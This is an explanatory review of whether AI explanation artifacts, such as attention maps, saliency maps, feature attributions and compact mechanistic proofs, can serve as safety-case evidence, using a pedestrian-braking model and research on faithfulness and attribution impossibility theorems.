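# Explanations and behavioral tests as evidence that an AI system is safe to deploy

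## What a safety case claims and what counts as evidence for it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and defense equipment, and developers now write them for automated vehicles and other AI systems. Much of the evidence is behavioral, meaning records of what a system did in tests or in use. AI developers often add explanation artifacts, which are anything they produce to show why a model gave an output, such as a heat map over a camera image, a list of scores or a written rationale. People disagree about how much a regulator can learn from these artifacts about what the system will do next.

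Suppose a company's driving model uses camera images to decide when to brake for pedestrians. The company shows its regulator a street scene with a colored overlay, brightest on a man stepping off the curb. The model braked, and the picture suggests that it braked because of the man. But to decide whether to allow thousands of cars with this model onto the road, the regulator needs evidence for a claim such as "within its operational design domain, the model fails to brake in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians."

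An encounter is any situation in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the maker intends the car to work, and the claim applies only within it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes geographical and time-of-day limits among these conditions. For example, a domain might be the streets of one city, in daylight, when there is no snow.

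The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, though *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses the same bound in an example. Actual regulations are less definite about the number. The first global regulations for fully automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). An earlier draft relied on a safety case instead of a single bright-line metric, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The 2022 text of the EU regulation does suggest 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion.

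A rough calculation connects that criterion to the braking claim. If a car has one encounter every ten hours and fails in 1 of 10,000, it fails once in 100,000 hours. To stay within the European figure, at most one in a hundred of these failures can be fatal. A regulator might well want a stricter claim, or a second sensor that can trigger the brakes when the camera model does not. Zhao and colleagues advise deriving the target for one component from the target for the whole system, and warn that a hard case may cause both the main channel and the backup to fail.

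### Claims, arguments and evidence

The usual British definition, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) takes from a defense standard, requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a particular use of the system in a particular environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. A safety case has to argue for an outcome, which is that the risk is acceptable. It is not enough to describe a process ("We tested the model with the best available techniques") or a product ("the design meets the standard"). The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

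*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artifact that establishes facts people can trust, such as a set of test results. An argument is the rule that connects the two by explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

For the braking model, the evidence might be logs of 50,000 encounters. In its argument, the company would then have to address how it chose those encounters, whether they resemble the ones its customers will meet, and whether it tested the same software it will ship. It would also have to use confidence bounds to show how many failures in 50,000 are compatible with a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

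If the company offered the heat map instead of the logs, the map may be decent evidence for the small claim that, on this image, these pixels contributed most to the model's output. To support the braking claim, the company would also need to show that the map is accurate, that the model handles other images in the same way, and that it brakes early enough once it has detected someone. Even then, the company would not have a failure rate. A model that misses one pedestrian in ten can produce the same heat map as one that misses one in a million, because the company made the map from an encounter that went well.

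Sometimes an explanation method can be applied only to some of the relevant cases. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) ran an off-the-shelf detector on two datasets of street video from moving cars, with a sample of 6,000 labeled pedestrians from each. The detector's box matched the labeled box closely enough to count as a detection for 4,386 pedestrians in one dataset and 4,747 in the other. Only these detections were eligible for heat maps, because the maps explain detections. The pedestrians a regulator would worry about are those the detector missed, and the 1,614 missed in the first dataset and 1,253 in the second had no maps.

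Florez-Zela still holds that a safety case must show which image evidence produced a detection. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposal for Britain's National Health Service, would also include attention visualizations and comparisons of model rationales in the clinical safety case as supporting validation evidence. Lee and colleagues list "empirical" and "mechanistic" evidence as separate families and expect real cases to mix categories. Mixing is fine as long as each item is assigned to a claim it can support. Zhao and colleagues do this by making reliability its own goal, with a numerical target, and placing interpretability under a separate goal for the remaining safety properties.

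### How developers make explanation artifacts

Many current models contain attention layers. An attention layer treats its input as a set of parts, such as words or image patches, computes a weight for each part, and passes on the weighted sum. The model already computes these attention weights, so a developer only has to read them out, and can draw them over a camera image as a heat map.

A saliency map is an image overlay that marks the pixels a method ranks as most important to an output. Some methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. D-RISE, introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), repeatedly hides random parts of the image and reruns the detector. Florez-Zela used 2,000 random masks on an 8-by-8 grid, with each cell as likely to be hidden as visible. Each time the detector still finds the pedestrian, the method adds to the scores of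 the visible regions, and the total scores over all the masks form the map. Other methods use the network's internal values. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes a technique that starts at the output and distributes relevance back through each layer to the pixels, in proportion to each neuron's contribution.

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score for its share in an output. For an image, the features are usually pixels or regions, and the scores make a saliency map. For a loan application, the features would be facts such as income and age, and the scores make a list.

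A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before or alongside its answer or action. The driving model might write "slowing for a pedestrian on the right" as it commands the car to brake. It generates those words the way a language model generates any text, from patterns it learned in training. This process does not guarantee that the words match the computation that triggered the braking.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers its units take on while it processes an input. They commonly record the activations for many images, some with pedestrians and some without, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart using only those numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the model contains information about pedestrians, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it brakes. Activations can also be used to make heat maps. EigenCAM,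 which Florez-Zela compared with D-RISE, displays the main pattern of variation in one layer's activations.

### Behavioral evidence, failure rates and the operational profile

Behavioral evidence for the braking model would be a log that lists the conditions of each encounter and whether the car braked. The EU regulation also states its pedestrian requirement in terms of conditions and behavior. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h, whatever maneuver the vehicle is performing. An inspector can check whether the vehicle meets this requirement without knowing how the model works internally.

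An assessor with enough such records can estimate a failure rate, which is the probability of failure per mile, hour, encounter or task, depending on the system. Zhao and colleagues count failures per unit of time for systems that run continuously, like flight control software, and failures per demand for systems that act only when needed, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Braking for pedestrians also happens only when needed, so the braking claim gives a failure rate per encounter.

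A failure rate also depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation arises in real use. The operational design domain sets out which conditions the maker allows, and the profile gives their frequencies. Zhao and colleagues write the probability of failure for a classifier as

$$\text{probability of failure} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{f_N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O_p(x)$$

where $x$ runs over all possible inputs, $f_N(x)$ is the network's answer, $f(x)$ is the correct answer, and $O_p(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ turns up in use. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right. The sum therefore adds up the frequencies of all the inputs on which the network is wrong.

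The profile can determine whether the claim is true. Suppose the braking model fails in 1 of 100,000 encounters by day and 1 of 1,000 at night. The overall rate is about 0.6 in 10,000 in a town where 5% of encounters happen at night, which makes the claim true, but about 2.1 in 10,000 in a town where 20% do, which makes it false. The model would produce the same heat map from the same image in both towns, so the heat map doesn't reveal this difference. A test record has a similar problem if the company gathered it in the first town and sells cars in the second, but the log at least shows how many encounters happened at night.

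### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome, since the judge would have been more careful with no explanation.

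Their other example is a deliberately absurd heat map over text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People who use this system would make better decisions, because they would learn to distrust the model when the map highlights punctuation. Yet the map reflects nothing about how the model reached its answers. So neither an explanation's usefulness to readers nor their approval of it proves that it is faithful. A regulator who finds the braking heat map convincing does so because she already knew that a man in the road is a reason to brake.

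The faithfulness of an explanation has to be tested separately. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss one such test, erasure, in which researchers delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. They think no explanation method will pass every such test, and would rather researchers measured how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs.

Faithfulness and plausibility may well go together to some extent. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them in explanations that language models wrote, on two datasets, with another model judging plausibility. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. But even a perfectly faithful heat map would not give the regulator a failure rate, because it would describe only one encounter.

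### Why people want explanations

Those who argue for using explanations in autonomous driving are mostly explainable AI researchers, some of them in the car industry. In their review of the field, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) expect developers to use explanations for debugging and passengers to use them to match their trust to what the car can do. They call explainable AI an essential tool for meeting safety requirements but acknowledge that it cannot make a system trustworthy by itself.

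*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025), a talk from the car-parts supplier Valeo, gives as one reason for explaining these models that nobody can test every situation. If a company knew that its model responds to the shape and movement of a body, it would have some reason to expect the car to brake for a person in a carnival costume, even if no test had included one. If it knew that the model responds to the white stripes of a crosswalk, it would expect trouble wherever people cross without them. Test logs alone might support neither expectation. This advantage depends on the explanation being faithful. The company can also check the prediction about crosswalks by staging some crossings away from the stripes.

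The crosswalk example also gives a second reason for wanting explanations: a model may get the right answer from the wrong cue. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training and test images are on crosswalks, a model that relies on the stripes will do well in the tests and badly on an ordinary street. Zablocki presents an experiment on finding such flaws. Participants studied a model that predicted whether a car could turn right, without being told that obstacles on both sides of the road influenced its answer. None of the 20 people who saw no explanations discovered this, compared with 65% of the 20 who saw counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input with the smallest meaningful change that makes the model change its output. The people who saw these explanations also predicted the model's decisions on new images more accurately, at 70% against 52%.

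This result comes from small groups and one flaw, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. It does not carry over to the heat map of the man on the curb. Zablocki rates methods that highlight parts of the input as low in interpretability and not faithful, but rates counterfactual explanations as faithful. They differ because making a counterfactual requires running the model on the altered image and observing that its output changes, so the explanation is already partly a behavioral test.

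Accident investigation is another reason to want explanations. After a crash, investigators want to know about a particular decision, and an explanation of a single output has the right scope for that, though it is too narrow to establish a failure rate. Kuznietsov and colleagues expect such explanations to help regulators judge whether a company took due care and who is liable. The EU regulation and the new UN rules already require vehicles to store data for these inquiries. In the EU, the record includes the time, the position and the software version. Investigators can use this kind of data to establish that the car did not brake, but the reason may lie in how the network processed a few camera frames. If the detector never registered the pedestrian, a method that explains only detections can't explain the failure, and investigators will have to rerun the model on altered versions of the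 scene to find out what it missed.

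## What mathematics says an explanation can imply about behavior

Some limits on explanation artifacts are a matter of arithmetic. The simplest case is an attention layer with only two inputs, say a patch of the camera image that shows a pedestrian and a patch that shows the road. The layer computes a weight $w$ and a value $v$ for each input. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the output is

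$$y = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2$$

Suppose the pedestrian has attention weight 0.9 and value 0, and the road has weight 0.1 and value 10. The output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and all of it comes from the road. A heat map of the weights would still be brightest on the pedestrian, whose weight affects the output only by leaving less for the road. If both values were 10, the output would be 10 for any weights that sum to 1, so the map could change completely while the output stayed the same.

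In real models the values are vectors, and the size of each vector's contribution is its length after the layer has multiplied it by its weight. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured weights and vector lengths in BERT, an early language model, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two paragraphs. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors for these are short. For the separator, length tends to fall as weight rises, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the short length largely offsets the large weight.

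Newer language models put much of their attention on the first token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this helps a model avoid mixing too much information between positions. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, and *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) puts the difference at 3 to 10 times. The token may still affect the model's output. Its short vector points in an unusual direction, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work reporting that the token carries global information that shapes the output. The size of the attention weight therefore doesn't settle whether the first token affects what the model does.

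With three or more inputs, different weights can give the same output even when the values differ. If the values are 0, 5 and 10, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 5, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle input is the brightest on the first map and the dimmest on the second. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves more generally that the output does not determine the weights when there are more inputs than independent directions among the value vectors. Long texts normally meet this condition in BERT, because each attention unit works with vectors of 64 numbers, while the sequences Kobayashi and colleagues used had 122 tokens on average.

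Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, think critics have made too much of the fact that part of the attention weights cannot affect the output. They subtract that part, and when they replaced one remainder with another, the model's predictions shifted. They are right that the remainder is unique, but wrong that its weights are never negative and can therefore be read as shares. For example, with values of 0, 5 and 10 and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, their method gives about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

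### Where a model looks and what it does

Even a unique set of attention weights does not include the values that the weights multiply. For example, suppose two models brake whenever the layer's output is above zero, and both put a weight of 0.9 on the pedestrian and 0.1 on the road, whose value is 0. In one model the pedestrian's value is 10, so the output is 9 and the car brakes. In the other it is −10, so the output is −9 and the car drives on. The two attention maps are identical, and multiplying the weights by the lengths of the values does not distinguish the models either, because 10 and −10 have the same length.

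An attention layer computes its weights and its values with different parameters. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) calls the two parts the QK circuit, which determines which inputs the model attends to, and the OV circuit, which processes those inputs. An attention map shows only the output of the QK circuit, so a regulator can use it to see which inputs the model attends to, but not how the model processes them.

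### The impossibility theorem for attribution scores

Feature attribution methods start from the model's output, so they would distinguish these two models by giving the pedestrian a positive score in one and a negative score in the other. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, compares the output when a feature has its actual value with the output when it has values drawn from reference data, then averages the difference over the possible orders of adding features. Integrated gradients, another popular method, moves in small steps from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way.

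Both methods are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its output on the reference. It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that someone who uses complete and linear scores to infer how a model will respond to a changed feature can do no better than random guessing.

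In the theorem, a person reading the scores is running a test with two possible answers, such as "a brighter coat makes the car brake harder" and "a brighter coat makes it brake less." The test has two accuracy rates, which are how often it is right when the first answer is true and how often it is right when the second is true. For a coin flip, these rates add up to 1. By the theorem, for a moderately rich class of models, the worst-case rates for any test based on such scores add up to at most 1.

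An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. The feature is the brightness of a pedestrian's coat, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the output is braking force on a scale of 0 to 10. In model A, braking rises steadily from 0 at brightness 0 to 10 at brightness 0.625, then falls steadily back to 0 at brightness 1. Model B is the mirror image, with its peak at 0.375. The coat in the picture has brightness 0.5, where both models give 8. Both models average 5 over all levels of brightness. By completeness, SHAP must therefore give the feature a score of 8 − 5 = 3 in both models, and integrated gradients, starting from black, must give it 8 − 0 = 8 in both.

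If the coat is a little brighter, at 0.6, model A brakes harder, at 9.6, and model B brakes less, at 6.4. Since the scores are the same, any rule for interpreting them must give the same answer for both models and be wrong about one. Adding more features does not help. SHAP and integrated gradients give a score of zero to any feature a model ignores, so by linearity, adding the same function of the other features to both models leaves the coat's score unchanged.

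The argument requires models flexible enough to do one thing near the actual input and make up for it elsewhere, and a reference that includes inputs outside the small region the question is about. In the example, if every reference coat had a brightness between 0.49 and 0.51, the scores would be more closely tied to the model's behavior in that range. Neural networks easily meet the first condition, and common choices of reference, such as a black image or a whole dataset, usually meet the second. The choice of reference also affects the scores, which is why the two methods gave 3 and 8 for the same model. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attribution methods as bundles of hidden mathematical choices of this kind.

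Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to some of the main uses of attribution, including finding spurious features, such as the stripes of a crosswalk, and recourse, such as telling a rejected loan applicant what to change. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* recommends defining the question exactly and then answering it by running the model many times. For the coat, the question might be whether braking stays above 7 for every brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. Running the models on altered images would soon show that both fail, model A on darker coats and model B on brighter ones. The paper's worked example takes about 20,000 evaluations, which a network that handles 30 images a second could finish in about 11 minutes.

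Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, similarly concluded from measured failures of saliency maps and attention that no method reliably explains models for every purpose, so each has to be validated on a defined task. But once the question is exact enough to query, the answer is a small amount of behavioral evidence about one scene and its variations.

### Whether real models are kinder

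The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models. A developer could reasonably reply that nobody would build model B, and that trained networks may behave much better than the worst case. The problem disappears in a linear model. If braking is 10 times the brightness, the SHAP score is 10 times the difference between this coat's brightness and the average coat's, so anyone can calculate the slope from the score. Attribution can support a prediction when there is independent reason to believe the model is simple in the relevant respect. For a large network, the developer would have to supply that reason, most likely by running the network on many inputs.

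Another option is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. The ordinary gradient, the slope of the output at the actual input, is not complete, but it distinguishes the two models because it is +16 for model A and −16 for model B. However, it is exact only for very small changes. Model A's gradient suggests harder braking at a brightness of 0.8, but braking actually drops to 5.3.

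Evidence suggests that explanations can also be unreliable in less contrived cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove an average-case result in which the inferred direction is wrong at least a quarter of the time. An explanation with that error rate would be a poor basis for predicting whether a car will brake. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared tree-based, linear and neural models that made equivalent predictions. Across 93,510 comparisons, explanations of models from different classes often differed on which features mattered, and the gap in agreement relative to models of the same class was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. Explanations of same-class models agreed perfectly in one experiment, but its design had removed all randomness from training, so this is weak evidence that they would agree in practice.

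Correlated features, which are common in real data, cause a further problem. In the crosswalk example, "pedestrian" and "stripes" carry almost the same information, and chance in training can decide which one the model relies on more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, under such correlation, no ranking of features can at once be faithful to the model, stay stable when the developer retrains it, and order every pair of features. For methods that explain a single model, the order of two correlated features can flip in up to half of retrainings. Averaging over many models gives a stable ranking but leaves such features tied. A flip may well be accurate, since the retrained model may depend more on the stripes, but then a company that ships the retrained model cannot rely on the explanation it gave for the old one.

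### Compact proofs

A different kind of explanation can imply something definite about behavior. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights. Gross and colleagues used such an explanation to prove mathematically that a model is right at least a certain share of the time. Their proof is the best counterexample to the idea that only testing can establish a failure rate.

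Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. In the researchers' explanation, the QK circuit gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the OV circuit copies whatever the model attends to, so the output is nearly always the largest number. The rest of the network has little effect.

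The proof consists of a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number, together with an argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The simplest such program runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It returns the exact accuracy, takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and can be written without understanding how the model works.

A shorter proof uses the structure of the network. If the model is right on certain simplified versions of an input, each with at most three different numbers in it, it must be right on the input too. Checking only the simplified versions takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than checking every input, and the proof still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation of the network. They treat the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each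 number, and they consider many smaller numbers together. They take only about 2²¹ operations, but the best guarantee falls to about 70%, and for some variants it is practically zero.

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is only approximately true, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Each omission may cause only a small error, but unless it is known how the errors combine, the proof has to allow for all of them pushing toward the wrong answer at once, and this allowance grows with every step of the calculation. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Guarantees were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, which is why *Evaluating Explanations*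 (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations.

So an explanation can yield a failure rate, but only under demanding conditions. It has to cover what the model does as well as which parts of the input it attends to, on every input, with a proven limit on the explanation's error. The proof also requires an exact definition of the right answer and of how often each input occurs. Both are easy to define when the task is finding the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a formula for whether a camera image contains a pedestrian, or for how often each image occurs on city streets. The 95.3% guarantee also allows one failure in 21 inputs, though the models actually fail about once in 1,250.

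### How far the proofs have scaled

Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied it to a kind of layer that earlier accounts of networks for modular addition (adding as on a clock face) had left unexplained. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. The new explanation led to a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time it takes to try every input. Both earlier explanations came from specialists who had studied the network's internals closely, so even careful expert work can produce an explanation that does not lead to a useful guarantee.

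Researchers wrote these proofs by hand for each task, which became the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove this obstacle with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. On a language model of 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, the procedure gave a meaningful bound within a single layer of one type but none for the whole model. The errors were too large, partly because features interact and the procedure treats each one separately.

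Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, have a more modest goal. Researchers often explain a language model through a simpler stand-in that imitates one of its layers. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far the stand-in can depart from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the gap widened so much in later layers that they doubt the features still mean anything. Retraining one stand-in cut the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to survive a change of synonyms. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, whose next-word prediction changes in 21% of cases when a single word is replaced. Their tools cannot yet handle a whole language model at once.

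The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates calculated from a model's weights rather than proofs. *Competing with sampling* states ARC's aim of outperforming random sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting the results. That makes behavioral testing the standard to beat. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models released in January 2026, suggests how hard that is. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC calculated from the weights that it fails on about one in 13,000 inputs. This matched the measured rate, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to find. The largest network ARC's researchers think they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 and identified several of its parts, but could not use these to estimate its accuracy well. ARC would consider even matching random sampling on that network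 a major breakthrough.

In May 2026 ARC beat sampling on much larger networks, but these had random weights and had not been trained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's new method matched the accuracy of sampling on some of these networks with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did especially well on rare events. Taking n samples gives almost no information about the probability of an event much rarer than 1 in n. With similar computation, ARC's method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than 1 in n. Such a method would be useful to a regulator worried about one missed pedestrian in 10,000. But it relies on simple assumptions about how activations vary. These assumptions are justified for random weights, but training can make them false, and ARC is still working on an extension to trained networks.

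## Experiments on attention weights and saliency maps

Even if the arithmetic about attention and attribution is correct, trained models might behave better than the constructed examples. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tested this on real networks, most of them far smaller than today's. They altered attention weights to see whether the output changed, and scrambled models to see whether the saliency map changed. They also gave people saliency maps and asked them to judge models with planted faults.

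### The dispute over attention weights

When Jain and Wallace wrote *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), researchers often highlighted the words with the highest attention weights and presented them as the reason for a model's answer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if this practice is sound, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

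In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace mainly tested BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions before an attention layer combines the results. The tasks included judging movie reviews, sorting news stories and detecting diabetes in hospital discharge notes. For each text, they ranked the words by attention and then by gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages ran from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. They also ranked words by how much the output changed when each was deleted, and this ranking agreed about as weakly with attention, at 0.05 to 0.44.

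Attention agreed much better with the gradient, at 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. In a BiLSTM, the vector at each word's position already contains information from the rest of the text, so a high weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since a long text has many irrelevant words that end up ranked in arbitrary order. But the gradient and deletion rankings generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, even though the same noise would have affected them too.

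Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with the same prediction. The weights they found were often almost as different from the originals as possible. An exception was the discharge notes of patients whom the model classed as diabetic. A few words probably decide those cases, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

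In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that an attention weight shows how much the output depends on the corresponding input to the attention layer, regardless of what happened earlier in the network. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the final layer. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. However, in their main results, for networks that attend to whole sentences, in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision. This is partly because a text can contain several sentences that would each be enough to classify it.

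They also removed items from the top of a ranking downward until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In all 16 models that mixed in context before the attention layer, ranking by gradient beat ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace found in their simpler network.

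### The reply and the later defense

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Movie reviews averaged 179 words and the output was only one number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights gave the same answer.

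Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention, by forcing the network to weight every word equally. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news stories, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They argued that altering attention proves nothing when the model doesn't need it, so they dropped the two news datasets.

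They then trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $\hat{y}$ stands for the predictions and $\alpha$ for the attention weights, with $a$ marking the new network and $b$ the original. The first term measures how far apart the predictions are and the second how far apart the weights are. The number $\lambda$ sets how hard training pushes the weights apart. On all four remaining datasets, the new network matched the original's F1 score (0.906 against 0.902 for movie reviews), while the average distance between their weights was at least 0.4 on a scale that ends at 0.69. The alternatives were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found, but they came from a real network.

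In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used attention weights to guide a simple model that processes each word in isolation. On movie reviews, the model scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. Results on two of the other three tasks were similar. So the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task.

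The pair of networks matters more for a safety case, though, because the two make nearly the same predictions but have quite different attention maps. A regulator who approved one because of its map would have trouble justifying a different decision about the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their result should make researchers hesitate before looking to attention for one true, faithful account of a model.

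Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace want attention weights to show which words were responsible for the output, so that different weights would have produced a different output. Serrano and Smith want the weights to rank items so that the smallest set the decision depends on comes first. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a plausible account can be an explanation, and that one decision can have several explanations, but they think the stricter demand makes sense for anyone who wants a faithful explanation. In their 2024 defense of attention, Naim and Asher use a counterfactual definition, in which a factor explains an output if the output would have been different without it.

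Naim and Asher ran their experiments on Wiegreffe and Pinter's older networks, although they expect the results to hold for modern ones. To show that attention makes a difference, they replaced each weight with 1 minus that weight and kept only the part that can affect the output. Predictions shifted by 0.06 to 0.18 on their distance measure, compared with 0.05 or less for Wiegreffe and Pinter's alternative weights. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the replacement weights for a text of $n$ words add up to $n - 1$ instead of 1, so unless they are rescaled, the network receives values that would never occur in use. Naim and Asher also report that the part of attention that affects the output is close to uniform, which would explain why equal weights work so well on some tasks. If so, a heat map of that part would be nearly flat, and a reader would learn little from it.

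*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) came closer to a regulator's concern by comparing a language model's attention when it failed and when it succeeded. The model was instructed not to use a certain word. In the cases where it was under the most pressure to use that word, the word received an average attention of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These are averages over the whole network, so a few of its attention units may well have behaved differently, but nobody could have used the averages to predict which answers would break the rule.

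### Scrambling the model to test the map

Saliency maps are hard to grade because nobody knows what the correct map for a trained network looks like. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested only whether a map depends on the model. They made a map for an image with a trained classifier, then replaced the learned weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and made the map again. Working back from the output, they randomized one more layer at a time until no learned weights remained, making a new map at each step and comparing it with the original. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

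The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for patterns) to mark broad regions. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive outlines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

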